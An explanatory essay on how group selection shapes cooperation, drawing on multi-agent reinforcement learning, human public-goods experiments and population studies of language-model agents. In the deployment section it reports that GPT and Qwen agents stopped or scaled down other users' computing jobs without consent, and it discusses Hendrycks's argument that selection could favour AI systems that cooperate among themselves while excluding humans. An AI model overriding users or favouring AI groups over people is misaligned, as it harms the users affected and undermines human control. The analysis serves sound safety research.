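In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) applied much the same method to simulated two-a-side football, drawing four of 32 agents at random for each match. The agents learned from goals scored and conceded, and from smaller rewards for running towards the ball and for moving it towards the opponents' goal. Evolution adjusted the weights of these rewards according to individual ratings based on team results. Early in training, both teammates chased the ball. The weight on running towards it then fell, and long passes became more common. In one test, a player had the ball with two opponents in front and a teammate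 to one side. Early agents completed 0 passes per 100 episodes with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other. Later agents completed 76 and 56.

In a second football project, *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021), the players had human-like bodies and each team consisted of two clones of one agent. Copying an agent therefore meant copying a whole team, and relatedness within teams was 1.

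OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the five-a-side video game Dota 2 in 2019, was trained without a population of competing agents. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a single network controlled all five players. It trained against itself in 80% of games and against its earlier versions in the rest.

| Competition | What agents learn from | What selection scores | Who plays together |
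|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | Game events with evolved weights | Individual ratings from team results | Four agents of similar skill, split at random |
| Football, 2019 | Goals and individual play with evolved weights | Individual ratings from team results | Four random agents |
| Humanoid football | Goals, with extra rewards for useful play | Results of teams of clones | Two clones per team |
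| OpenAI Five | Own and team-average rewards, minus the opponents' average | Nothing | Five copies of one network |

The designers of OpenAI Five controlled how far teammates shared rewards with a parameter called *team spirit*, τ. If a player earns ρ and its team earns an average of ρ̄, the player learns from

(1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

In the five-player public goods game with B = 3 and c = 1, each player learns only from its own reward at τ = 0 and only from the team's average reward at τ = 1. A contribution lowers the contributor's own payoff by 0.4 and raises the team average by 0.4, so once τ exceeds 0.5, contributing increases the reward the contributor learns from.

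Low team spirit (τ) worked best at first because each player could more easily learn which of its own actions had led to reward. In Berner and colleagues' comparison, τ = 0 led only very early in training, before 0.3 and 0.5 overtook it. The researchers later raised τ to 1 in the main training run.

### Why a shared win is a weak test

A win gives every member of a team the same result. Suppose an agent's effort raises its team's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and a win is worth 1 to each member. The agent then gains 0.1 on average, minus any personal disadvantage from the effort, which is close to zero in these games. For example, the simulated footballers never tire, and a player that hangs back gets no private benefit that counts towards its rating.

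In real group conflicts, however, a soldier who hides during a battle shares in the victory and avoids the risk of death. If hiding is worth 0.2 to the soldier who hides, and each soldier who fights adds 0.1 to every soldier's expected share of the victory, then every soldier does better by hiding. But in a group of five, each soldier who hides lowers the group's expected benefit from victory by 0.5 and gains only 0.2, so the soldiers face a social dilemma even though they share the victory.

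The learning signals still contained some conflict of interest. A footballer with a high weight on running towards the ball had an incentive to crowd out its teammate. Selection counted only match results, so it could reduce that weight without opposing pressure from individual scores. The experiments are therefore good evidence that selection on team results can correct a badly chosen reward, but they provide little evidence that prosocial agents can withstand teammates that gain by exploiting them, because no such teammates took part.

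### Teams whose members have mixed motives

In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2023), Radke, Larson and Brecht studied teams in settings where a dilemma remains. Each agent learns from a weighted sum of its own reward, its team's average reward and the average reward across the whole system. The three weights, which add up to 1, are the agent's *credo*.

Sharing rewards within a team may not be enough to produce cooperation when the dilemma extends beyond the team. Suppose six agents in three pairs play a single public goods game, where a contribution costs c = 1 and produces B = 3, split equally among all six. Contributing lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.5 and raises its partner's by 0.5, so the pair's average stays the same while the average of all six rises by 0.33. An agent that cares only about its pair is therefore indifferent to contributing. An agent that also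 cares about its own reward needs to weight the average reward of all six at least 1.5 times as heavily as its own.

Radke and colleagues found that two kinds of mixed credo produced significantly higher average rewards than full common interest, with rewards also fairly equal among agents. A likely reason is that an agent can learn little about the effect of its own actions from a reward shared by everyone. But the researchers chose the credos themselves, so the experiments do not test whether selection among agents would preserve them.

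*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) let alliances form during play. In each training episode, Baker randomly divided agents into groups and set how much each agent shared in the rewards of others in its group. Agents received only a noisy signal of these relationships, so they had to judge from behaviour who was on their side. Baker then tested them without reward sharing.

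In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained only on their own payoffs always defected. Agents trained with random reward sharing learned to cooperate with each other and to defect more often against a partner that always defected. When rewards were either fully shared or not shared at all, and agents knew which, they never learned to reciprocate. An agent that knows it shares its partner's reward has no reason to watch for defection. Agents trained only with fully shared wins may have the same weakness.

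In another game, five agents each chose a partner in every round or sat out. Two agents that chose each other received 2 points each. An agent whose choice was not returned lost 2, while the agent it had chosen gained 1. If Alice left Bob to pair with Eve while Bob still chose Alice, Alice would earn 3 points and Bob would lose 2. Agents trained only on their own payoffs formed no pairs, but those trained with random sharing formed pairs that mostly lasted until the end of the episode, even though one of the five was always left out.

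Exclusion was more serious in Oasis, a survival game in which three agents compete for enough food for two and can attack one another. After random-sharing training, agents earned more reward on average and died less often than after selfish training. But two agents usually allied against the third, which suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, whereas deaths after selfish training were spread fairly evenly. An agent whose share of the deaths rose from one third to 90% would die more often than before unless total deaths fell by a factor of at least 2.7. The average reward can therefore rise while the excluded agent becomes worse off.

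### Experiments with human groups

In *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016) tested whether people contribute more when their group can be eliminated. They assigned 168 students in Valencia to groups of four. In every round, each player received 50 units and decided how many to put into a common account. The experimenters doubled the contributions and divided the total equally among the group's members (B = 2 and c = 1 in the notation of the public goods game).

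The students knew in advance what would happen after ten rounds. Eliminated players stopped playing but still received 50 units per round.

| Condition | What happened after round 10 | Average contribution, rounds 1–10 | Average contribution, rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Play continued | 35% | 25% |
| Group comparison | Groups learned whether they were in the lowest-earning third | 42% | 35% |
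| Individual elimination | The lowest-earning third of players left, and the rest formed new groups | 36% | 23% |
| Group elimination | The lowest-earning third of groups left | 92% | 62% |

Eliminating individuals did not help, because a player improved its own chance of survival by contributing less than others. The threat of eliminating groups produced very high contributions from the first round. Players were responding to incentives, since no group had yet disappeared and nobody had copied a successful one. Once the threat had passed, contributions in the surviving groups fell from 85% to 28% over ten rounds. By the last round, only two of the eight surviving groups contributed more than half of their endowment.

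The financial incentive to contribute was weaker than the players' contributions suggest. A player who withheld everything for the first ten rounds gained 250 units, while members of surviving groups later earned about 310 units more than eliminated players. Contributing therefore made financial sense only for players who thought their contributions had at least an 80% chance of deciding whether their group survived. Eckel and colleagues could not tell whether a sense of threat, group identity or both made people contribute so much.

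Training does not automatically create this kind of incentive. An agent that learns only from rewards within an episode does not respond to the prospect of its group being deleted later, unless the designer includes deletion in the reward.

The groups in Valencia could not harm each other, so the experiment measured only cooperation between insiders. When Efferson and colleagues simulated repeated interaction combined with group contests, the strategies that evolved were often cooperative towards insiders and uncooperative towards outsiders. They then ran an experiment in Papua New Guinea, pairing people with partners from their own group or a different one. People reciprocated in ways that sustained cooperation with insiders, but not with outsiders. This result fits a history of repeated interaction combined with group conflict, though one experiment cannot rule out other origins, such as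 local norms or past disputes.

### How altruism and hostility can evolve together

Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles proposed an explanation for this pattern in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007). In their model, each individual inherits two traits. One determines whether it is an altruist, which helps its group at its own expense. The other determines whether it is tolerant or *parochial*, meaning hostile to other groups.

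Altruism and parochialism are each a disadvantage on their own. A tolerant altruist is worse off for helping others, and a parochial non-altruist misses out on the benefits of peaceful exchange with other groups. Only individuals with both traits fight. They risk their lives, but groups with more fighters tend to win wars and replace the losers. In simulations of conditions that early humans probably experienced, neither trait could spread alone, but the two could evolve together.

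The populations tended towards one of two states. In one, most individuals were parochial altruists and wars were frequent. In the other, most were tolerant and selfish, and groups traded peacefully. The two-level replicator equation helps explain why both states can last. The equation treats the strength of group competition, λ, as fixed, but individuals in these populations can change it. Parochial individuals cause wars, which raise λ and favour altruists. When parochial individuals are rare, there are too few wars for groups of altruists to spread much.

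The model shows that war could have supported altruism, but not that altruism requires war. Selection between cages made Muir's hens less harmful to their cage-mates, even though they could not attack hens in other cages. Whether selection between groups encourages hostility depends on whether a group can improve its position by harming others.

### Humans as the outsiders

Dan Hendrycks applied this concern to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that AI systems will vary, that new systems will inherit features of earlier ones, and that some kinds will spread more than others. Those are the conditions for natural selection, and he expects competition between companies and between militaries to favour selfish systems. He also argues that the mechanisms that made humans cooperative may not extend to relations between AI systems and people, or may even make those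 relations worse.

Kin selection, reciprocity and group selection could each make AI systems cooperate better with one another while leaving humans out. Kin selection favors helping similar agents, and an AI system is likely to have more in common with other AI systems than with humans. Reciprocity gives an AI system little reason to help people who can no longer offer it much in return. Group selection favors the groups that perform best, and AI-only groups may outperform groups that include humans.

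Capture the Flag is a small example of the last point. In tests by Jaderberg and colleagues, teams of one human and one agent had only about a 5% chance of beating teams of two agents. The agents could cooperate with human partners they had never met, but a process that copied whole teams according to how often they won would still favour teams without humans.

The strongest reply to Hendrycks is that people, unlike nature, can choose what to select for. In *The selfish machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Just as breeders can select for docility, developers can copy systems that are obedient and unaggressive. On this view, even fierce market competition need not favour selfish systems if buyers want helpful ones. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they escaped human control and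 reproduced on their own.

Their reply weakens the claim that selection will inevitably make AI systems selfish, but it offers less reassurance about how those systems will treat people who have no say in the selection. Breeders have produced guard dogs that are gentle with their owners and aggressive towards strangers. A company could similarly select agents that serve its customers well at the expense of everyone else. Developers that ignore harm to outsiders may also have an advantage over those that take it into account, which is the kind of competitive pressure Hendrycks describes.

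### What a group score must include

A designer can see which behaviour a score favours by separating an action's effect on the group from its effect on outsiders. The table compares three possible scores for four actions.

| Action | Effect on own group | Effect on outsiders | Score: own total | Score: own total minus outsiders' | Score: own total plus outsiders' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute to the group | +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
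| Raid outsiders | +1 | −3 | +1 | +4 | −2 |
| Sabotage outsiders | −1 | −3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Help outsiders | −1 | +3 | −1 | −4 | +2 |

All three scores reward cooperation within the group, so cooperation among teammates is not evidence that a score is safe for outsiders. Scoring a group by its own total favours raids. Subtracting the outsiders' total also favours sabotage, which leaves everyone worse off. OpenAI Five's training used a difference of this kind, subtracting the opponents' average reward from each player's reward. That makes sense in a game that only one team can win, but would be a poor choice for agents that later have to work alongside other teams.

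Competition for a fixed number of places can have the same effect even if the designer scores each group only by its own total. Suppose m groups have equal scores and leave copies in proportion to them. An action that changes a group's own total by G and the combined total of the other groups by H increases its share of the copies when

G − H/(m − 1) > 0

Harming a rival by 1 point is worth as much as gaining 1 point when there are two groups, but only a ninth as much when there are ten. The sabotage in the table gives a group a net advantage when there are two or three groups, no net advantage when there are four, and a net disadvantage when there are more. Groups therefore have less reason to harm each other when many are compared at once than when they compete in a series of one-on-one contests.

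Adding competitors does not help outsiders who aren't competing for places, such as human bystanders. These outsiders' losses affect the group's share only if the score includes them. If the score counts each point of their gains and losses with weight v, the raid in the table no longer benefits the group when v exceeds one third. The weight needed to prevent a raid depends on how much the group can gain for each point of harm, so a weight that prevents one kind of raid may permit another that gains more for the same harm.

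An average over outsiders is also insufficient because it can hide severe harm to a few of them, as the average reward in Oasis did. A designer can also record the worst-off outsider's result and compare it with what that outsider would have received if the group had been absent. The calculation must still include outsiders who die or drop out, just as Muir's count of eggs per hen housed included hens that died.

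Some protections work better as rules than as parts of a score. In the 2019 football game, Liu and colleagues switched off physical contact between players, which made fouls impossible. In the game with humanoid players, by contrast, players could collide and fouls carried no penalty. A rule like the one in the 2019 game holds however strongly selection favours winning, but it covers only the kinds of harm that the designer has thought of.

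## Groups and selection among language model agents

A language model agent's behaviour depends on its prompt (its written instructions) as well as its network weights, so people can copy and vary agents without training them, by passing on a prompt or switching to another model. The closest test of group selection on prompts is *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (2026), by Luis Celiktemel, Edward Eichhorn and colleagues. According to Huynh and colleagues, the evolving prompts collapsed into defection when selection acted on individuals but stayed prosocial when it acted on groups, as the theory predicts. Several other experiments put language models in groups but do not copy the groups, or do not copy anything, and their results are easy to mistake for group selection.

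### Imitation among 512 simulated users

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated users who copy each other's choice of AI assistant. They asked three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for three repeated games. Half the prompts asked for a Collective strategy, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half asked for a Selfish one. The model that wrote each strategy then turned it into a program, which produced 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game.

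Each game lasted 20 rounds. The programs could see how many of the other players had cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones. In the public goods game, c = 1 and B = 2. In the collective risk game, every player gets 2 points in a round if at least half the group contributes, and anyone who doesn't contribute gets 1 extra point. In the common resource game, each player takes a single or double share of a stock that then regrows. If everyone takes a double share, nothing is left to regrow.

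The simulation gave each of 512 users a model and an attitude. In every generation, it formed random groups of 4 (or 64, in separate runs) until each user had played four games. Each user then compared scores with one other user chosen at random, and was more likely to adopt that user's model and attitude if that user had scored higher. Users who switched drew a new program from the matching set. Each user's model and attitude also had a 0.25% chance of mutating.

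The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total a group can earn and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

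Selfish users took over in large groups, and welfare collapsed. Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection likely kept Collective users common in two of the three games with groups of four. Small random groups are more likely than large ones to consist entirely of Collective agents. If those groups do much better than the rest, other users may imitate their members, even though most Collective users in mixed groups do worse than Selfish ones.

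### Why Collective users survived in small groups

The theory of random groups counts against this explanation. In random groups, always-contributing agents gain only if B/n exceeds c, and in the four-player public goods game B/n is 0.5 and c is 1. The following calculations are not from the paper, but they apply its rules to simplified strategies.

An agent that always contributes scores 0.5 points less per round than one that never does. Under the paper's imitation rule, a small minority of contributors would shrink by about 12% per generation, while mutation would convert 0.25% of the other users to contributing. These effects balance when about 2% of users contribute. The actual Collective share was 40%, much closer to the 50% that mutation would produce if attitude did not affect scores.

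One of the paper's own checks also fits poorly with group selection. Willis and colleagues say that group selection acts on differences in score from lucky groupings. Playing more games averages out this luck, but when they increased the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, the Collective shares in small groups hardly changed (40%, 19% and 54%). In theory, luck should make little difference, because a lucky grouping helps a Selfish agent as much as a Collective one.

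They also varied how strongly scores affected imitation. The Collective share in groups of four fell from 53% at the weakest setting to 18% at the strongest in the public goods game, and from 61% to 12% in the common resource game. If small groups had given Collective users a real advantage, stronger selection should have increased their share.

A more likely explanation for the public goods result is that the programs respond to earlier rounds. In a group of four, Claude's most typical Collective program contributes in the first round. After that, it always contributes if at least two others did in the previous round, and has a 70% chance of contributing if one did and a 25% chance if none did. Even Gemini's most typical Selfish program, which starts by defecting, has at least a 50% chance of contributing after a round with two or more contributors, except in the last round.

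One contribution can therefore lead to others. In a group of four, an agent loses a net 0.5 points by contributing and gains 0.5 from each contribution by someone else, so it breaks even if its contribution leads to one more by another player later in the game. In a group of 64, it loses a net 0.97 points and gains 0.03 from each contribution by someone else, so it needs 31 more to break even. A single player in the larger group also has much less influence on the number of contributors that the others see.

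Group size matters a lot under a strict version of this behaviour. Suppose Collective agents contribute in the first round, then continue only if every other member contributed in the round before, while Selfish agents never contribute. In a group of four, an agent with three Collective co-players earns 40 points in total if it is Collective and 21.5 if it is Selfish. If any co-player is Selfish, a Collective agent earns 0.5 points less than it would have as a Selfish one, because it contributes in the first round. Being Collective therefore earns more on average once Collective agents make up about 30% of the population, but in groups of 64 they would need to make up about 95%.

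This is close to what Willis and colleagues describe, since the whole gain comes from all-Collective groups. But that gain depends on contributions stopping in all the other groups after one round. If agents ignored earlier rounds, all-Collective groups would be just as common, but Collective agents would still decline.

The common resource game has a simpler explanation, because holding back can benefit the agent that does it. Suppose an agent is in a group of four where one other member always takes a double share and the other two always take a single share. Over 20 rounds, the agent collects about 23 units if it takes single shares, but only about 12 before the stock runs out if it takes double shares. In a group of 64, one agent's restraint hardly affects the stock.

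In the collective risk game with four players, an agent gains by contributing only if exactly one of the other three contributes, because its own contribution then decides whether the group reaches the threshold. In random groups, the chance of this is at most 44%, but it must exceed 50% for contributing to raise an agent's average payoff. In small groups, Collective users also did worst in this game.

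A program's attitude, Collective or Selfish, is an imperfect guide to its behaviour. At the end of the common resource runs with groups of four, 43% of users had Collective Gemini programs and 41% had Selfish ones. Under the strongest selection, users with Selfish Gemini programs reached 87% of the population, and welfare rose to 94%. In small groups, Gemini's Selfish programs evidently took little enough to preserve the stock.

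An experiment could separate these explanations by changing the programs and the groups independently. One version would keep random groups of four but replace each program with one that contributes at a fixed rate regardless of earlier rounds. If Collective users still made up about 40% in the public goods game, the make-up of the groups would explain the result. The calculation for random groups, however, predicts a fall to a few percent. A second version would keep the original programs but give every group the same mixture of attitudes. If Collective users then declined, their survival would depend on all-Collective groups; otherwise, responses to earlier rounds would be enough even in mixed groups.

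### Teams that compete but are never copied

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested whether language models cooperate more when their teams compete. They took the idea from Efferson and colleagues' work on humans. Six agents based on the same model formed two teams of three and played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The prompts called the moves "action_a" and "action_b" to avoid suggesting which was cooperative. Every five rounds, each agent drafted a plan, criticised it and revised it.

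The researchers ran each of three tournaments five times per model.

| Tournament | Opponents | Goal stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated interaction | All other agents | Highest personal score |
| Group competition | Only the other team | Highest group score |
| Combined | All other agents | Highest group and personal score |

Two of the models cooperated most in the combined tournament, as the researchers had predicted.

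| Model | Repeated interaction | Group competition | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14b | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Cogito was the exception. It cooperated most when it faced only the other team, and distinguished least between teammates and opponents. It also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of play, so Tonini and Galke suspect that it didn't fully understand the game.

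The study varied the agents' instructions and opponents, but it didn't test group selection, because it never copied or removed an agent or team. When teammates play each other, mutual cooperation earns their team 6 points, one-sided defection earns it 5 and mutual defection earns it 2. An agent told to raise its team's score therefore has a direct reason to cooperate with teammates. Teammates never met in the group competition tournament, but they played six of the 15 matches in the combined one. This makes it hard to tell how much of the difference in average cooperation came from the stated goal and how much from the choice of opponents.

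The first moves are more informative, because agents did not yet know who their opponent was or which team it belonged to. Qwen3 cooperated on 39% of first moves in the combined tournament and 27% under repeated interaction, while Phi4 cooperated on 43% and 29%. This suggests that cooperation extended beyond partners the agents recognised as teammates, but the new goal could still explain the increase. The researchers could have isolated the goal's effect by changing only the sentence that stated it and keeping the matches the same. They would have needed teams with different prompts, and a rule for copying the winning team's prompts, to test group selection.

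### Why copying needs a neutral control

Adding a copying step creates another problem, because a language model that rewrites a prompt or strategy may push the text in a particular direction even without selection. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) explain that this objection applies to an influential early experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024). Agents played a game in which they could donate resources to each other. After each of ten generations, the top half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies with advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5 and fell with GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that these changes might reflect a bias in how the models wrote new strategies rather than selection.

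Pilgrim and colleagues gave 20 agents arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and another charged them for each token (a short piece of text) they produced. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones that used rewritten versions of prompts from the five most profitable survivors. In a neutral condition without selection, they replaced two random agents per round with rewritten copies of random others. The agents had no information about payments or bankruptcy, so they could not adjust their behaviour to the market.

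| Condition | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| Charges per token | 37% | 10% |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% |

Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% under fines. It rose about half as much in the neutral condition, although that rise was not statistically significant across ten runs, so selection may not explain the whole increase under fines. Selection still had an effect, since final accuracy was significantly higher under fines than in the neutral condition.

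An experiment on group selection would need the same kind of control, which would keep the groups, copying and rewriting but choose parents at random. The control was less necessary in Willis and colleagues' simulation because their mutations changed attitudes equally often in both directions, so the neutral result for attitude is known to be 50%.

The market that charged for tokens also shows how selection can damage a trait nobody is scoring. It never penalised wrong answers, but agents that wrote less also reasoned less, so accuracy collapsed. Prosocial behaviour could disappear in the same way if it tends to occur with something users pay to avoid, such as long deliberation.

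### Selection without groups

Selection can also favour cooperation among language models without group structure, if agents can make their help conditional. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas. Without added mechanisms, all but the oldest model, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. The researchers then added mechanisms that let agents benefit from cooperating. Agents could play the same partner repeatedly, hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew in advance, or agree to contracts with payments that depended on each player's move.

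The six models started with equal shares, which replicator dynamics then updated over 1,000 steps to represent users moving to better-performing models. In the table, 0 is the average score when everyone defects and 1 is the average score when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
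| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection therefore strengthened whichever behaviour the arrangement already rewarded. But Tewolde and colleagues point out that universal defection remains stable under all these arrangements, so a population that starts with more defectors might not recover. Selection in the simulation was also limited to six existing models, with no new variants that might have exploited the cooperators.

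Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) found a similar advantage for cooperation in pairs. He extended the method of *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), in which models write aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Populations of 12 agents started with four of each kind and copied high scorers until only one kind remained. The cooperative kind won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompting style, and the neutral kind narrowly came first in the other two.

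Errors weakened this advantage. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, aggressive strategies won more often in all 12 combinations. When eight of the 12 agents also started out aggressive, aggressive strategies won 52–77% of the time.

Zúñiga Bolívar notes an apparent conflict with the findings of Willis and colleagues and suggests that population size or the selection method might explain it. The number of players in each game may also matter. An agent with only one partner can stop helping a defector without hurting anyone else, but in a group of 64 anonymous players, withholding help also hurts contributors.

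Population size also matters when it is close to group size. Huynh and colleagues applied imitation to their six-player game with a shared pool and a target. Within a group, a player who pays less always ends up at least as well off as one who pays more. When the population was a single group of six, selection therefore favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to skip the last payment. At a 90% risk of loss, groups chosen by selection reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if the model was chosen at random.

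With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, selection instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed an exact equal share, at both moderate and high risk. The change occurred at a population of seven or eight. In these larger populations, a player that caused its group to miss the target could do worse than players in other groups. This result did not hold under weak selection or when the researchers removed one of the candidate models. At low risk, Qwen3-235B did best at both population sizes.

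### Groups, copies and fitness in deployment

Outside the laboratory, users and firms separately choose which agents to copy, adopting models or prompts that have worked for others. These copies can be inexact. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, users who imitated someone took on the same model and attitude but not the same strategy, because users often can't see their assistant's strategy. An agent's fitness is how often people choose it, which depends mainly on what it does for them. An assistant that leaves part of a shared quota for others helps people who have no say in whether its user keeps it.

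Agents that share a resource are one kind of group. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams in which each agent served a different user with a single coordinator that served all the users. In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a coordinator. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Teams also did worse than the coordinator at scheduling clinic appointments when patients' information arrived in pieces, at merging code before a deadline, and at arranging group orders and bookings.

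In the computing environment, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to 16. Adding a team lead with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size. Selfishness was not the main problem. Paliskara and colleagues did not copy or select any agents, but their findings show that a poor group result is weak evidence of free-riding. Selecting for willingness to help might not fix a team in which no agent takes responsibility for setting priorities.

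Their results also suggest a risk in selecting agents by group performance. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or scaled down other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, and episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it. Selection on total value could therefore favour agents that override some users for the sake of the group.

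A firm is a more natural unit for group selection. If it gives all its staff the same assistant and replaces that assistant when the firm as a whole does badly, selection works on teams of clones. If each employee chooses whichever assistant helps that employee most, selection works on individuals, and an assistant that takes credit or computing time from colleagues' assistants can spread within the firm. The firm may then lose business to competitors, but this counts as selection between groups only if other firms copy the competitors' arrangements.

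Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, modelled a related choice among human users, who could let AI produce most of their work or use it only for suggestions. Relying on AI raised an individual's skill faster but reduced the variety the group could learn from. In one comparison, populations that used AI for suggestions had lower median skill at first but overtook the others after 18 generations. Heavy reliance on AI still took over when people copied successful individuals from the whole population. Using AI for suggestions could spread through selection between groups only when group boundaries were strong. The same condition would apply to firms choosing assistants, and a firm's boundaries are weak if employees change jobs often or copy prompts from the internet.

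Agents may move between groups less readily than their users do. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) placed eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups. Agents did not leave for a richer group on their own initiative, even when moving was free, but many of those based on weaker models moved when invited. Such loyalty would limit migration only where agents, rather than users or firms, choose the group.

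Assortment is also hard to arrange when nobody controls which agents meet. Two assistants meet because their users want the same appointment or share the same server. Firms that use one assistant internally create some assortment. Copies of a popular model meet often, but that alone is not assortment, because partners must be more alike than random pairing would make them.

The owner of a shared platform, such as a marketplace or a computing service, is the nearest equivalent to a matchmaker. An owner could publish agents' records or let agents choose partners, but records alone may not be enough. In Tewolde and colleagues' tests, agents that changed partners every round and could see their partners' past behaviour achieved only 23–32% of the possible gain from cooperation. Contracts and mediators worked much better, and a platform can offer them without identifying which agents are prosocial.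 However, the platform needs a way to enforce payments or carry out the mediator's plan, and someone has to account for the interests of affected people who have no agent on the platform.
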